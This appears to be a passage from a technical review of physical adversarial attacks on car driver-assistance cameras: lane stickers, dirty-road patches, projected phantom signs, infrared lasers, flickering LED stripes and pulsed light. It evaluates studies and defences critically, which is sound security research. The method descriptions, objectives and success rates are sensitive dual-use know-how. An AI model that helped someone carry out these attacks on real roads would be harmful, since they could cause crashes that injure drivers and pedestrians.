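Choosing stickers by hand is slow and doesn't show how small they can be. Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021) automated the process in *Too Good to Be Safe*. Several of them worked at Keen Lab, and they used the same car model and software version as the 2019 work, so their result extends that finding but does not independently confirm it on another system.

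They described each candidate by its physical properties, such as length, width, position and brightness, and calculated how it would look in the camera image. This kept the search to marks that someone could actually make. They then gave each candidate x the score

S(x) = V_lane(x) / V_perturb(x)

V_lane is the network's total confidence over the pixels of the false lane. V_perturb is the total brightness the mark adds to the pixels of the camera image. A high score means that a faint mark produces a strong lane, and a mark that produces no lane scores zero.

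Jing and colleagues did not have the network's parameters, so they had to use search methods that need only the score. They compared five, and particle swarm optimisation produced the best marks. It starts with random candidate designs and moves each one towards a mixture of its own best version so far and the group's best so far.

In five scenes, the best marks were 1 to 5 cm wide and brightened the ground by 7 to 28 steps on a scale of 255. Long, narrow marks worked best. Scores ranged from 108 on dirty ground to 579 on clean, bright ground, where a faint mark stands out more. Clean, well-lit roads were among the easiest places to create a false lane, even though they are what an engineer would hope to find inside an operational design domain.

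Outdoors, the team could not reproduce such small differences in brightness, so it used plain white stickers, which were more visible than the faintest digital marks. The network still detected a false lane as the car approached, in both bright and dark surroundings. With two stickers, the detection was stronger in the dark at distances of 7 metres or more.

Jing and colleagues then let the car steer itself through a crossroads at an average of more than 40 km/h. It followed the false lane, moved 5.1 metres sideways and continued in the oncoming lane. They describe one such drive and give no success rate. Tesla confirmed that the attack could change the car's behaviour, repeated that drivers must pay full attention, and mentioned no plan for a fix.

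Suggested defences include rejecting lines that are unusually thin or turn sharply, and checking the car's position against other sensors. A size check would be easy to add and might stop these stickers, but an attacker can also distort the lane that the system detects without drawing anything that resembles a line.

### A patch that looks like road dirt

Both Tesla road tests took place where lane lines were missing. Sato and colleagues objected that a lane-keeping system is designed for roads with lane lines, so the 2019 attack fell outside its operational design domain. They set out to attack a system within that domain and chose OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system that owners can add to more than 80 car models, because it is open source. Access to the code also made the attack white-box.

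The attack uses a dirty road patch, a sheet laid on the lane and made to look like an asphalt repair with pale stains. The optimiser can only brighten the grey base, and the stains must stay darker than the lane lines. Where the patch covers a lane line, the attacker redraws the line in the same place. A person therefore still sees the correct lane.

Sign attacks lower or raise the probability of a label, but a lane has no label to change. The attacker would ideally optimise the steering angle directly, but the controller's calculations do not show how a small change in each pixel would affect it. Sato and colleagues used the slope of the desired path instead:

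Σ_t Σ_d ∇ρ_t(d)

The sum runs over the camera frames t and the points d along the path. The optimiser raises or lowers it, depending on whether the path should bend left or right. The controller steers to follow the path, so bending the path moves the car sideways. A separate penalty keeps the stains faint.

The optimiser also has to work out what the camera will see once the car begins to turn. It starts from a recording of an ordinary drive along the chosen road and goes through it in order:

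1. It converts a frame to a view from above and inserts the current patch.
2. It converts the frame back to the camera's view and runs the lane-keeping software to get a steering angle.
3. A simple model of the car's motion calculates where that steering would take the car.
4. It shifts and rotates the next frame to match the new position, and repeats the steps.

After the last frame, the optimiser calculates how to improve the patch for each view and combines the results, giving more weight to views in which the patch fills more of the image. It then reruns the recording with the new patch and repeats the process until the calculated sideways movement is large enough. With this method, one recording can replace thousands of test drives.

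Sato and colleagues tested their dirty-road patch attack, which disguises the patch as stains on the road, on 40 ten-second clips of real driving in California, half from highways and half from local roads. They attacked each clip to the left and to the right, for a total of 80 scenarios. An attack succeeded if it moved the car 0.735 m on a highway or 0.285 m on a local road within 2.5 seconds, enough to reach the lane line. With the faintest stains, 97.5% of attacks succeeded, and with the two stronger settings, all of them did. Successful attacks took between 0.886 and 0.903 seconds on average, depending on the setting.

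The team also compared the patch with two simpler attacks over the same area of road.

| Length of patch | Dirty road patch | Patch optimised for one frame | Solid white lines drawn on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66.25% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 18 m | 82.5% | 8.75% | 13.75% |
| 24 m | 90.75% | 21.25% | 31.25% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% | 53.75% |

The one-frame patch accounted for random shifts and rotations, much as RP2, the stop-sign method, accounts for varied views, but it did far worse than the patch that accounted for the car's own turning. The last column suggests why the Tesla stickers worked where they did. According to Sato and colleagues, those stickers covered less than 5 metres, and on OpenPilot even a 12-metre drawn line rarely had an effect when real lane lines were present. Tesla's network might have reacted differently.

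The results depend on large patches, each 5.4 m wide and, in the main test, 24 to 36 m long. Attacks using eight smaller pieces still succeeded in 93.8% of cases. Using smaller pieces makes the attack easier to carry out but still leaves a lot of material on the road.

Sato and colleagues also checked the documentation of popular lane-keeping systems and found none that listed such a patch as a situation the system could not handle. An ODD attribute for road surface condition might record a repair or some dirt, but it would not distinguish ordinary stains from stains that bend the detected lane, because the difference lies in how the stains are arranged and how a particular network responds.

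### Crashes in simulation and in a real car

The 80 scenarios used digitally altered recordings, so the team tested printing and camera effects separately. They built a road at one-twelfth scale, laid a printed patch on it and pointed OpenPilot's own camera device at it. The optimiser had predicted a steering angle of 23.4 degrees to the left, and the system output 24.5 degrees. Without the patch, it output 0.9 degrees to the right. With the patch, the angle stayed between 20 and 24 degrees in 12 lighting conditions, with light levels ranging from sunrise to overcast midday.

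The researchers next ran OpenPilot in a driving simulator in two scenes, a highway with a concrete barrier on the left and a local road with an oncoming truck. They started the car from 18 positions in each scene and ran the test ten times from each position. The car hit the barrier or the truck in all 360 runs. This was a closed-loop test, but the patch was 70 m long, about twice the longest one in the recorded scenarios, and the simulation left out automatic emergency braking.

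The real-car test used a 2019 Toyota Camry with OpenPilot on a quiet dead-end road. The researchers placed cardboard boxes just outside the lane and drove at about 28 mph. The car hit them in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten without it. For the attack, the researchers fed false lane data from their simulation directly into the software in place of the lane network's output. They did not lay a patch because it would have blocked the road, and they had no access to a private test track.

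The miniature road shows that a printed patch can produce a false lane, and the Camry test shows what happens after the car has accepted one. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that they never tested the whole attack by driving a real car over a real patch. This matters because motion, vibration, dirt and the car's exact position could all weaken the effect from one frame to the next. They tested some of these factors digitally, and the attack still succeeded at least 95% of the time when the car was on average a metre away from its predicted position.

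The Camry's other safety features did little to help. The lane departure warning did not sound because it relied on the same false lane. The forward collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, an average of 0.46 seconds before impact. Automatic emergency braking never activated. The team attributes this to Toyota's cautious settings, which trigger braking only when a collision is extremely likely. Cardboard boxes at the edge of a lane may also be a poor substitute for a vehicle, which would make the result weaker evidence about braking for an oncoming car.

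### Whether a driver can take over in time

Tesla objected that the researchers had altered the road, which is true of every lane-marking attack. The need to alter the road affects how likely an attack is, but it does not make the car's response safe. Tesla's stronger argument is that a supervising driver would correct the steering, which depends on the driver having enough time to react.

Suppose a car 1.8 m wide travels in the centre of a lane 3.6 m wide. The gap between its side and the lane line is

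(3.6 − 1.8) / 2 = 0.9 m

At a sideways speed of 1 m/s, the car reaches the line in 0.9 seconds. Sato and colleagues assume an average driver needs 2.5 seconds to react. By then the car would have moved 2.5 m, and all but 20 cm of its width would be in the next lane.

The 2.5-second reaction time comes from a California handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds to see and recognise a hazard and at least another 0.75 seconds to act. Sato and colleagues chose it as the shortest of several official figures, some of which were 3 seconds. These figures describe braking in ordinary driving, but the team argues that taking back the wheel from an automated system takes a similar time, and probably longer, because drivers come to rely on the automation. They cite a simulator study in which 40% of drivers failed to avoid a crash that came 6.2 seconds after Autopilot stopped working.

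Other estimates of driver reaction time are shorter than 2.5 seconds. The early version of the dirty-patch work used 2.3 seconds, and Jing and colleagues used 1.20 to 1.35 seconds for unexpected events. The choice matters more at low speeds. In the early version of the dirty-patch work, a car at 78 mph moved 0.745 m sideways in 0.9 seconds, while a simulated car at 45 mph took 1.3 seconds to move the same distance. At those average rates, crossing a 0.9 m gap would take about 1.1 seconds at 78 mph and 1.6 seconds at 45 mph. A driver who reacts in 1.35 seconds might just catch the car at 45 mph but would be too late at 78 mph, and a driver who needs 2.5 seconds would be too late at either speed.

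Jing and colleagues put the time for their 5.1-metre swerve at only 0.918 seconds, but this figure needs more caution because they derived it from the car's speed. It implies an average sideways speed of about 5.6 m/s, half the car's speed of 40 km/h, so the car would have had to travel at 30 degrees to the road from the start. A real car needs time to turn that far, so the driver probably had longer. However, the car could have met oncoming traffic well before it had moved the full 5.1 metres.

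A driver might avoid the problem by spotting the patch and taking over early. Sato and colleagues showed 100 people a sequence of pictures from the driver's seat and asked at each point whether they would take control. Even with the most visible stains, fewer than 25% said they would do so one second before the car left its lane. At 2.5 seconds before, fewer than 15% said they would take over for the two fainter patterns, about the same as for a clean repair. The survey was online and the patches were digitally inserted, so people in a moving car might behave differently. Still, the answers are plausible, since drivers often pass over repaired and dirty asphalt.

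A driver with both hands on the wheel may resist as soon as it turns, and none of these reaction times directly measures that response. Even after the car crosses a line, a late correction may prevent a crash if the adjacent lane is empty. Driver takeover therefore reduces the harm from such attacks, but the timings don't support Tesla's claim that it removes the concern, particularly at highway speed or beside oncoming traffic.

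### Other systems and later tests

It is unclear how far these results extend to other cars. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models* (2022) notes that researchers had shown each attack on only one type of lane detection. OpenPilot's network fits curves to the lane lines, while the Tesla's classifies each pixel as part of a line or not. Sato and colleagues tested three OpenPilot networks with different designs. Patches succeeded at least 90% of the time on the network they were computed for and 63% of the time on average when moved to another. That is substantial transfer, but all three networks came from the same developer.

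More recent studies still use OpenPilot. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) found it highly vulnerable to patches that target lane centring and cruise control. The system often failed to detect a vehicle close in front, and even without an attack it sometimes braked hard only at the last moment. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) ran closed-loop simulations of OpenPilot and LMDrive, a driving system built on a vision-language model, and judged both by their final driving decisions.

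*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) contrasts the dirty road patch with attacks on object detection that fool the network in more than 70% of cases but don't change the car's behaviour. This is probably because a car that misses a stop sign in one frame may detect it in the next, still in time to stop, whereas lane estimates feed into the steering continuously, so a run of small errors adds up to a change of direction.

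The Model S is the only car in these studies whose factory-fitted lane keeping followed false markings on a real road. Its software dates from 2018, so the result is weak evidence about Teslas sold in 2026, whose networks and safeguards may respond differently.

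## Road tests with projected and displayed images

Stickers and patches stay on the road until someone removes them. An attacker can also use light alone, by projecting a picture onto a surface or showing it on a screen. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested these pictures, called phantoms, on two commercial advanced driver-assistance systems (ADASs), the Mobileye 630 and the one in the Tesla Model X. The phantoms were ordinary pictures with no computed pattern.

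An object detector learns to reproduce the boxes and labels that people have added to pedestrians, cars and signs in camera images. An object's outline, edges and colours are usually enough to label it correctly, and a photograph of a pedestrian has the same outline and colours as the pedestrian. If the training images include no projections labelled as false, training does not penalise the network for treating a projection as a real object. Faster R-CNN, for example, marks people pictured in advertisements as pedestrians.

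A human driver can use more cues than a detector to tell a projected image from a real object. A pedestrian projected onto the road lies flat on it, and bricks or leaves show through a sign projected onto a wall or a tree. Real stop signs aren't placed in treetops, and they don't vanish after half a second. Much of this information is also in the camera's images, but a detector that processes each frame separately can't use movement or duration, and ordinary training doesn't make it check the surface or the surroundings.

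### A pedestrian, a car and a stop sign in front of a Tesla

The team first tested a Tesla Model X with version 2.5 of the Autopilot hardware. They projected a pedestrian onto a closed road and drove towards it with the cruise control set to 18 mph. The car detected an obstacle and braked automatically, slowing to a recorded 14 mph. *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a WIRED article republished by Ben-Gurion University, says instead that the car stopped. The same hardware also mistook a projected car for a real one, according to Nassi and colleagues' web page on the study.

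In *Demo*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues next tested a Model X with hardware 3. They imagined an attacker who hacks an internet-connected billboard and adds a road sign to an advertisement. Instead of hacking a real billboard, they put a 42-inch television on a campus road and played a McDonald's advertisement in which a stop sign appeared in one corner for 500 milliseconds. The car, driving on Autopilot, detected the sign and stopped in the middle of the road.

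The car might have slowed down for the television, which stood in the middle of the road. A drive towards the unaltered advertisement would have shown whether it did, but *Demo* reports none. The phantom is the likelier cause because the dashboard showed a stop sign.

To find out how briefly a phantom could appear and still be detected, the team projected stop signs onto a white screen 2 m in front of the car. They made 24 videos at 24 frames per second. The sign appeared for one frame of every second in the first video, two frames in the next, and so on, and its timing within the second changed each time. The Tesla detected every sign that lasted ten frames (about 0.42 seconds) or longer.

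A sign lasting k frames appeared 25 − k times in its video, so if the team played each video once, the ten-frame result rests on 15 appearances. When something happens in all n of n independent trials, its true rate is, with 95% confidence, at least

0.05^(1/n)

For n = 15, the lower limit on the success rate is 82%, which is good evidence that the effect is reliable on that car with that screen. *Demo* does not report the number of drives in the billboard test. One successful drive would give a lower limit of only 5%, assuming no failures went unreported.

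| System | Image | Time shown | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X, hardware 2.5 | Pedestrian projected onto the road | – | Slowed from 18 to 14 mph |
| Model X | Stop sign projected onto a screen | 0.42 s or longer | Detected every time |
| Model X, hardware 3 | Stop sign in an advertisement | 0.5 s | Stopped in the road |
| Mobileye 630 | Road sign, in the billboard study | 0.125 s | False notification |
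| Mobileye 630 | Speed-limit sign projected onto a screen | 0.1 s | False notification |

Published accounts disagree about these times. The study's web page gives 125 milliseconds for the Tesla advertisement, whereas *Demo* gives 500. *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by “phantoms”* (Moiseev, 2021), which reports on a talk by the researchers, gives 125 milliseconds for the Mobileye and about 400 for the Tesla, as does the WIRED article. The web page therefore probably gives the Mobileye's figure for the Tesla by mistake. The 500 milliseconds in *Demo* may be approximate, because *Demo* also gives the duration as nine frames, which would mean an unusually slow 18 frames per second.

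A manufacturer could require a sign to stay in view for longer before the car reacts, but this would also delay the car's response to real signs. At 60 km/h, a car travels 7 m in 0.42 seconds and almost 17 m in a full second. An attacker could also leave the phantom up for longer, although drivers would then be more likely to notice it.

### Speed-limit signs and the Mobileye 630

The Mobileye 630 is an add-on camera and display that warns the driver but does not control the car. Nassi, Nassi and colleagues, in *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector*, fitted one to a car and drove at about 25 km/h towards signs projected onto a white screen. The device accepted speed-limit signs in every colour scheme they tried, including black and white, but rejected signs in all seven incorrect shapes, among them a triangle, a star and an arrow.

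Nassi and colleagues also projected 21 numbers, most of which do not appear on real speed-limit signs. The device ignored 15 and displayed a limit for the other six. For instance, it read 69 as 60, and both 180 and 190 as 110. The researchers conclude that incorrect signs are effective at misleading the system, but their table shows that it filtered out most of them.

The team made 20 drives for each hour of the day. The attack had some success at every hour but worked best in the evening and at night, when a projection stands out more. An ODD attribute for illuminance would record how dark the road was, but not that one of the signs was a projection.

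In the most realistic test, a drone carrying the projector shone a 90 km/h sign onto a building beside a city street with a 30 km/h limit, and the Mobileye displayed 90. The researchers suggested three further tests: flashing a sign within a billboard advertisement, projecting a false lane, and projecting in infrared light that drivers cannot see.

### When the camera and the radar disagree

The Model X braked for a pedestrian projected onto the asphalt, although neither its forward-facing radar nor its ultrasonic sensors could have detected a solid object there. Nassi and colleagues suspect a "better safe than sorry" policy, in which the software acts on an obstacle that only the camera detects. This is a guess about a closed system, but it is consistent with the car's behavior.

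A car that ignores every object a second sensor fails to confirm will sometimes ignore a real pedestrian. Ben Nassi told WIRED that such a system would probably have some accidents.

Charlie Miller, then the lead security architect at the driverless-car company Cruise, replied in the same article that lidar solves the problem because it measures distance regardless of the picture on a surface. His argument is convincing for the projected pedestrian, where lidar would measure only flat road, but less so for signs, because a real stop sign is also a flat picture on a panel. The car would need a further check, such as a map of known signs or a rule against accepting signs in the middle of a billboard. Nassi's team did not test any cars with lidar.

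Tesla responded to the researchers as it had about stickers on the road, saying that Autopilot is for attentive drivers who are ready to take over. But sudden braking also endangers the people behind. A driver can cancel the braking with the accelerator, but must first realise that there is no reason to stop, and a sign shown for half a second in the corner of an advertisement is easy to miss.

Nassi and colleagues also argue on their web page that phantoms are easier and safer for the attacker than earlier methods because they require no special expertise or knowledge of the target network, use equipment that costs a few hundred dollars, and leave no evidence at the scene. The tests support the claim that attackers don't need to know the network, because plain pictures worked on two closed commercial systems.

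The claim that phantoms leave no evidence is true at the roadside, where there is no sticker to find. However, the car's camera has recorded the phantom, so footage may survive if the car stores it. A drone is visible while it hovers, and hacking a billboard may leave records on its computer. An investigator would still need a reason to look, and the driver may not know why the car braked. An ordinary advertisement that shows a road sign could cause the same reaction without an attacker.

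### Four networks that check whether a sign is real

The researchers' proposed defence, GhostBusters, takes each sign that the car's detector has found and decides whether it is real. Four small networks each receive different information:

- The context network gets the area around the sign, with the sign itself blanked out, and estimates whether a sign belongs there.
- The surface network gets the sign in full colour and looks for textures such as brick or leaves.
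- The light network gets only the brightness of each pixel, because a projected sign usually gives off more light than a painted one.
- The depth network gets the optical flow, which is how far each point has moved between frames. Near objects move further across the image than distant ones as the car drives.

A fifth network combines the internal results of the other four into one decision. Splitting the task keeps the system from relying on brightness alone, which would be the easiest cue to learn and probably the easiest to fake.

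To test GhostBusters, a defence that detects phantom signs, researchers filmed real signs while driving through a city at night, and phantoms projected onto nine surfaces. On 5,108 test images, GhostBusters caught 99.4% of the phantoms without rejecting any real sign. A single network trained for the same task caught 97.6%. Phantoms fooled seven published sign detectors between 81.2% and 99.7% of the time without GhostBusters, and less than 1% of the time on average with it. Each check took 1.2 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a moving car.

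These results may not hold on other roads. The team set aside a fifth of its images for testing, so the test phantoms probably lay on the same nine surfaces as the training phantoms. The phantoms were also projections of signs, so pedestrians and billboard screens remain largely untested. The test produced no false alarms, but some could still occur on the road. Even if all 5,108 images had shown real signs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as one in 1,700, and each false alarm could make a car ignore a real stop sign.

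An attacker who knows about the defence would look for a smooth surface where a sign would be plausible. The depth network helps little there, since real signs are flat too. The attacker could also add computed noise to the picture. In tests against eight such white-box attacks, the combined system was on average more than 50% more accurate than its member networks were alone. But all eight were existing methods, and an attack designed for GhostBusters might do better.

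### Patterns computed for a projector

GhostBusters can only check signs that the detector has found, so it cannot catch an attack that hides a sign. Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020), in *SLAP*, carried out such an attack by projecting a computed pattern of coloured light onto a real stop sign so that networks no longer detected it. Like the sticker attacks on stop signs, SLAP needs either the target network's parameters or a pattern that transfers to that network.

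Printed stickers can be black or white on any background, but a projector can only add light to what is already there, and most colours projected onto red paint come out as some shade of red. The team therefore shone a series of test colours onto a sign, filmed the results and trained a small network P to predict them. If x is the sign and w the projected image, P(x, w) is what the camera will record. The search minimises

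E_{t,m} [ J( f( t + m · P(x, w) ) ) ] + λ‖P(x, w) − x‖_p + TV(w)

As in RP2, E averages over many views, here random street backgrounds t and random changes m to the sign's size and angle. J is the probability that the target network f assigns to "stop sign", summed over all its boxes if f is a detector. The λ term limits how much the sign's appearance changes, and TV penalises sharp differences between neighbouring parts of the pattern, which a camera would blur.

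Lovisotto and colleagues filmed the sign indoors from up to 12 m away, at several levels of ambient light. The table gives the share of frames in which each network missed the sign when the pattern was computed for that network.

| Ambient light | YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN | GTSRB-CNN | LISA-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 100% | 97.1% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 300 lux | 96.5% | 14.0% | 48.0% | 100% |
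| 600 lux | 17.8% | 0.4% | 7.2% | 57.5% |

For comparison, outdoor light is about 400 lux at sunrise or sunset on a clear day and about 18,000 lux on a sunny day, so the attack is limited to dusk, dawn, night and very dark days. A driving system restricted to bright daylight would be fairly safe from it. Few of the attacks described so far depend so heavily on a condition that an ODD already records.

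The team also drove towards the sign at 10 to 15 km/h shortly before sunset, with the headlights on, and filmed it from about 18 m to 7 m away. GTSRB-CNN and LISA-CNN missed the sign in every frame, and the two detectors missed it in more than 77% of frames. The networks analysed phone videos, and no driving system was running in the car. A production car that remembers a sign after one correct detection might well have stopped. The projector stood only 2 m from the sign, although the team calculates that stronger projectors could work from 7.5 to 13 m away.

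How well the patterns transferred to other models also depended on the light level. At 120 lux, patterns computed for YOLOv3 or Mask R-CNN hid the sign from Google's commercial image-recognition service in every frame tested, all from within 6 m. At 600 lux, the YOLOv3 patterns hid it in 23.7% of frames and the Mask R-CNN patterns in 16.7%.

SentiNet, a defence that looks for a small area of the image with an unusually strong influence on the network's output, missed the projections in about 95% of cases because the light covers the whole sign. Retraining the networks on altered images worked better. At 120 lux, it cut the attack's success rate from almost 100% to 20% for GTSRB-CNN and to 0.06% for LISA-CNN. It lowered each network's accuracy on ordinary signs by less than half a percentage point. The team did not compute new patterns against the retrained networks, so these figures probably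 overstate the protection.

### Painted walls

In a March 2025 video, Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer, tested the reverse of a phantom, a real obstacle that looked like empty road. He blocked a road with a foam wall painted to look like the road continuing into the distance. ZME Science reports that a Tesla Model Y on Autopilot drove through it at 40 mph. A Lexus with a Luminar lidar, which measures the distance to the wall regardless of the paint, stopped. According to The Car Guide's *Tesla’s Autopilot Fooled by Wile E. Coyote, Engineer Mark Rober*, the Lexus avoided a collision in all six of the video's tests.

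OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Vulnerability Exposed in Demonstration Tests* (2025) classifies the crash as a hazard rather than an incident because it caused no harm beyond damage to the wall.

According to Hagerty's *Never Stop Driving #137*, critics accused Rober of taking money from Luminar or holding its shares. Such a financial tie would not explain why the car failed to brake, but it might have affected which runs he showed. Others pointed out that Autopilot had switched itself off just before the impact. Rober published further footage and, according to NDTV, said he did not know why Autopilot disengaged 17 frames before the car hit the wall and that his feet were not on the pedals. If the video ran at 30 frames per second, the car was then about 10 m from the wall. Stopping from 40 mph takes roughly 20 m even with hard braking, so the car should already have been braking when Autopilot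 disengaged.

A more substantial objection, reported in Singh's *New 'Wile E. Coyote' Wall Video*, was that Rober had used Autopilot rather than Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance software. Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the test with FSD. InsideEVs reports that his Model Y, with hardware 3 and FSD 12.5.4.2, failed on several attempts and that he had to brake each time. According to Futurism, the car detected the wall only when it was almost touching it. FSD alone therefore did not solve the problem on the older hardware.

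Paul then tried a Cybertruck with hardware 4 and FSD 13.2.8, which stopped by itself in both runs that MotorBiscuit describes. Supercar Blondie reports that a 2024 Model Y with hardware 4 also stopped repeatedly, but the other reports don't mention that car. The newer system may well stop more reliably, but two stops in two runs are compatible with a true stopping rate as low as 22%. Paul also tested the Cybertruck in the evening, when a painted daytime scene may have stood out from the darkening road around it. Driving both vehicles at the same wall several times each in the same light would show whether the hardware and software made the difference.

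## Camera experiments with infrared, flickering and pulsed light

A driver who looks in the right direction can see a projected pedestrian or a painted wall, but a camera also records things that human eyes miss. It responds to near-infrared light, usually reads out the image row by row, and often merges several exposures into one picture. An attacker can use any of these differences to change the camera's image while the driver sees an ordinary road or, at most, a lamp.

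An ODD attribute for brightness would not record these changes. Engineers usually state illuminance in lux, which weights light by the eye's sensitivity to it, so infrared light adds almost nothing to the reading. A light meter that averages over time gives the same reading for a fast-flickering lamp and a steady lamp with the same average output.

### Infrared light on traffic signs

Most cameras have a filter that blocks infrared light because it distorts colours. Some driving cameras lack this filter so that they work better in the dark. Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Reflections*, believe that the Tesla Model 3's cameras lack it, but note that manufacturers seldom disclose whether they use the filter. Without it, infrared light leaks through the sensor's red, green and blue filters and appears in the image as purple, magenta or orange.

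Researchers shone a round spot of infrared laser light onto real stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. The attacker aims at the stationary sign, so does not have to track the car. The researchers photographed a range of spots, simulated the ones in between, and searched for the position, size and brightness that most reduced a sign-recognition network's confidence in the correct label. This search requires the network's confidence scores but not its parameters. Indoors, from 3 m away, the optimised spots fooled the network every time in all eight combinations of sign and network. Randomly placed spots fooled the stop-sign networks at most 20% of the time.

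The team then drove an automotive camera towards the signs, starting 12 m away. The table gives the share of frames in which each classifier misread the sign.

| Sign | Classifier's training signs | Night, 5 km/h | Night, 13 km/h | Day, 5 km/h | Day, 13 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | American (ARTS) | 100% | 100% | 98% | 91% |
| Stop | German (GTSRB) | 99% | 85% | 85% | 80% |
| Speed limit | American (ARTS) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
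| Speed limit | American (LISA) | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The daytime result is weaker than it looks because the team measured an average of 982 lux, far below the about 18,000 lux of a sunny day, and moved the laser closer to the sign, from 3 m to 1.5 m, to get enough power onto it safely. In a separate test with a speed-limit sign, the attack succeeded every time with the laser up to 25 m away and failed beyond that. The classifiers also received signs already cropped from the image. When Sato and colleagues tested whole detectors indoors, YOLOv3 missed the stop sign at 6 m, the distance for which they had computed the attack, but found it at 4, 5 and 7 m.

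The attack worked at least 90% of the time on all four cameras tested, but the infrared spot had a different colour on each. On two of the cameras, one or both speed-limit classifiers never gave the wrong label that the simulation had predicted. An attacker could therefore expect an error without knowing which one. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) suggests that attackers may be better able to choose the label at somewhat longer infrared wavelengths than that of Sato's main laser, because common sensors respond very similarly there. It reports average success above 90% for almost all camera positions, and its tests include drives past the sign at 10 and 30 km/h. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) replaces the fixed spot with a spinning infrared display, which lets the attacker change the pattern or switch it on only when needed.

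An infrared filter would remove the effect of any pattern, but the manufacturer omitted it so that the camera could see at night. Sato and colleagues instead looked for speckle, the grainy pattern that laser light makes on a rough surface. Their detector caught 96% of attacks but also flagged 6.7% of clean images, which is too many for a car that checks every sign. It would probably also miss infrared light from non-laser sources, which produce little speckle.

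PatchCleanser, a provable defence that covers parts of the image in turn, certified a wrong label for 13% of the images on average, even without an attack. The method only works if a partly covered object remains recognisable, but hiding the left side of the 3 in "35" can make the number look like "85".

### Coloured stripes from flickering light

Most car cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes each row of the image slightly later than the row above. If a lamp brightens and dims during this time, some rows record more of its light than others, and stripes appear in the picture. For a lamp flickering f times a second and a delay of t_row between rows, the pattern repeats after

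1 / (f · t_row) rows

If a camera reads one row every 20 microseconds, light flickering at 500 Hz produces a pattern that repeats every 1 / (500 × 0.00002) = 100 rows. People can't see flicker above roughly 50 to 90 Hz, so the lamp looks steady to them.

The stripes also depend on the exposure time t_exp, during which each row collects light. If f(t) is the lamp's brightness at time t, row v receives the average

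g(v) = (1/t_exp) ∫ f(t) dt, from v·t_row to v·t_row + t_exp

With an exposure of 2 milliseconds, every row collects exactly one cycle of the 500 Hz light, so all rows receive the same amount and the stripes vanish. With 0.5 milliseconds, each row collects only a quarter of a cycle, so the amount varies between rows and the stripes are strong.

The stripes that a flickering lamp creates in a camera image shift from frame to frame. At 30 frames a second, a 500 Hz lamp completes 16⅔ cycles per frame, so each frame starts at a different point in the cycle from the last. A traffic sign also moves and grows in the image as the car approaches. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents GhostStripe, an attack designed to handle both problems. It illuminates the sign with coloured LEDs, tracks the approaching car from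 the roadside and adjusts the flicker to keep the stripes in place on the sign.

The team tested it on the default main camera in the reference design of Apollo, Baidu's driving system. They drove the camera towards a stop sign at about 10 km/h on partly cloudy days, recording the sign from 32 m to 10 m away. They then ran the video through a sign classifier they had trained.

The version that required no access to the car made the classifier misread the sign in an average of 81.5% of frames when the team knew the network's parameters and 73.4% when it did not. The most common wrong label appeared in only about half the frames, because the attacker could not control where on the sign the stripes fell. A second version used a sensor attached to the camera's power wire to detect when each frame began. It produced the attacker's chosen label, "priority road", in 83.2% and 82.4% of frames on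 average. The paper's introduction gives the results of the two versions' best runs, 94% and 97%. Without adjustment for timing or movement, the LEDs caused errors in 54.5% of frames.

Long exposures can defeat the attack, as the formula implies. The Apollo camera takes 30 microseconds per row, and a stop sign 0.75 m tall covers about 150 rows at a distance of 20 m, so the camera starts the last row of the sign about 4.5 milliseconds after the first. In the laboratory, an exposure of 1/250 second, or 4 milliseconds, blurred the stripes so much that the classifier never gave the chosen label. With exposures of 1/750 second or shorter, the attack worked at all the distances tested. Guo and colleagues argue that a moving car needs short exposures anyway to avoid motion blur. At night, however, a camera may need longer exposures, which may weaken the stripes even though the LEDs stand out more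 in the dark.

GhostStripe depends more on the camera than the infrared spots do. The attacker needs to know the camera's focal length, sensor size, resolution and frame rate, and to estimate its exposure time. The equipment can target only one vehicle at a time. Success also depends on the sign's shape. With the camera stationary 16 m away, the version of the attack that requires neither access to the car nor knowledge of the network's parameters fooled the classifier in 81.9% of frames for a stop sign but in none for a yield sign.

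### Light pulses between exposures

A single exposure cannot capture detail in both a dark tunnel and the bright road beyond it, so high dynamic range (HDR) cameras often take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them. The merging method relies on the light staying the same throughout. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) aim a pulsed lamp at the camera. The pulses add more light to some exposures than to others, which can make the merged picture too bright or even too dark.

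The team tested seven cameras indoors in low light, with the lamp 2 m away. They compared the pulses with steady light of the same measured brightness and with flashes at random frequencies. Half the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and 33.7% of those from a Wyze security camera were at least 80% darker than under steady light. The Wyze camera switched on its night lighting in all ten trials with the pulses and in none of the 20 with the two comparison lights. On the other four cameras that had or may have had HDR, no frame darkened that much, and three of these cameras mostly produced brighter pictures than under steady light.

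The seventh camera took only single exposures, and it also lost at least half its brightness in 27% of frames. It lost 80% or more in only 1% of frames. Pulsed light therefore also disturbs cameras in ways that don't involve HDR merging, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the damage on the closed commercial cameras came from that merging.

For the driving test, the researchers used a comma 3X, a device that runs OpenPilot, in a parked car with the lamp 3 m directly in front. An orange traffic cone became at least 50% darker in 23% of frames, while a speed-limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter, with glare around them. With an object ahead, OpenPilot's display normally showed a red blocked path, but under the pulses it showed no path. The researchers compared the pulses with the lamp switched off rather than with steady light, so ordinary dazzle might explain part of the result.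 The car never moved, so the test does not show whether it would have braked.

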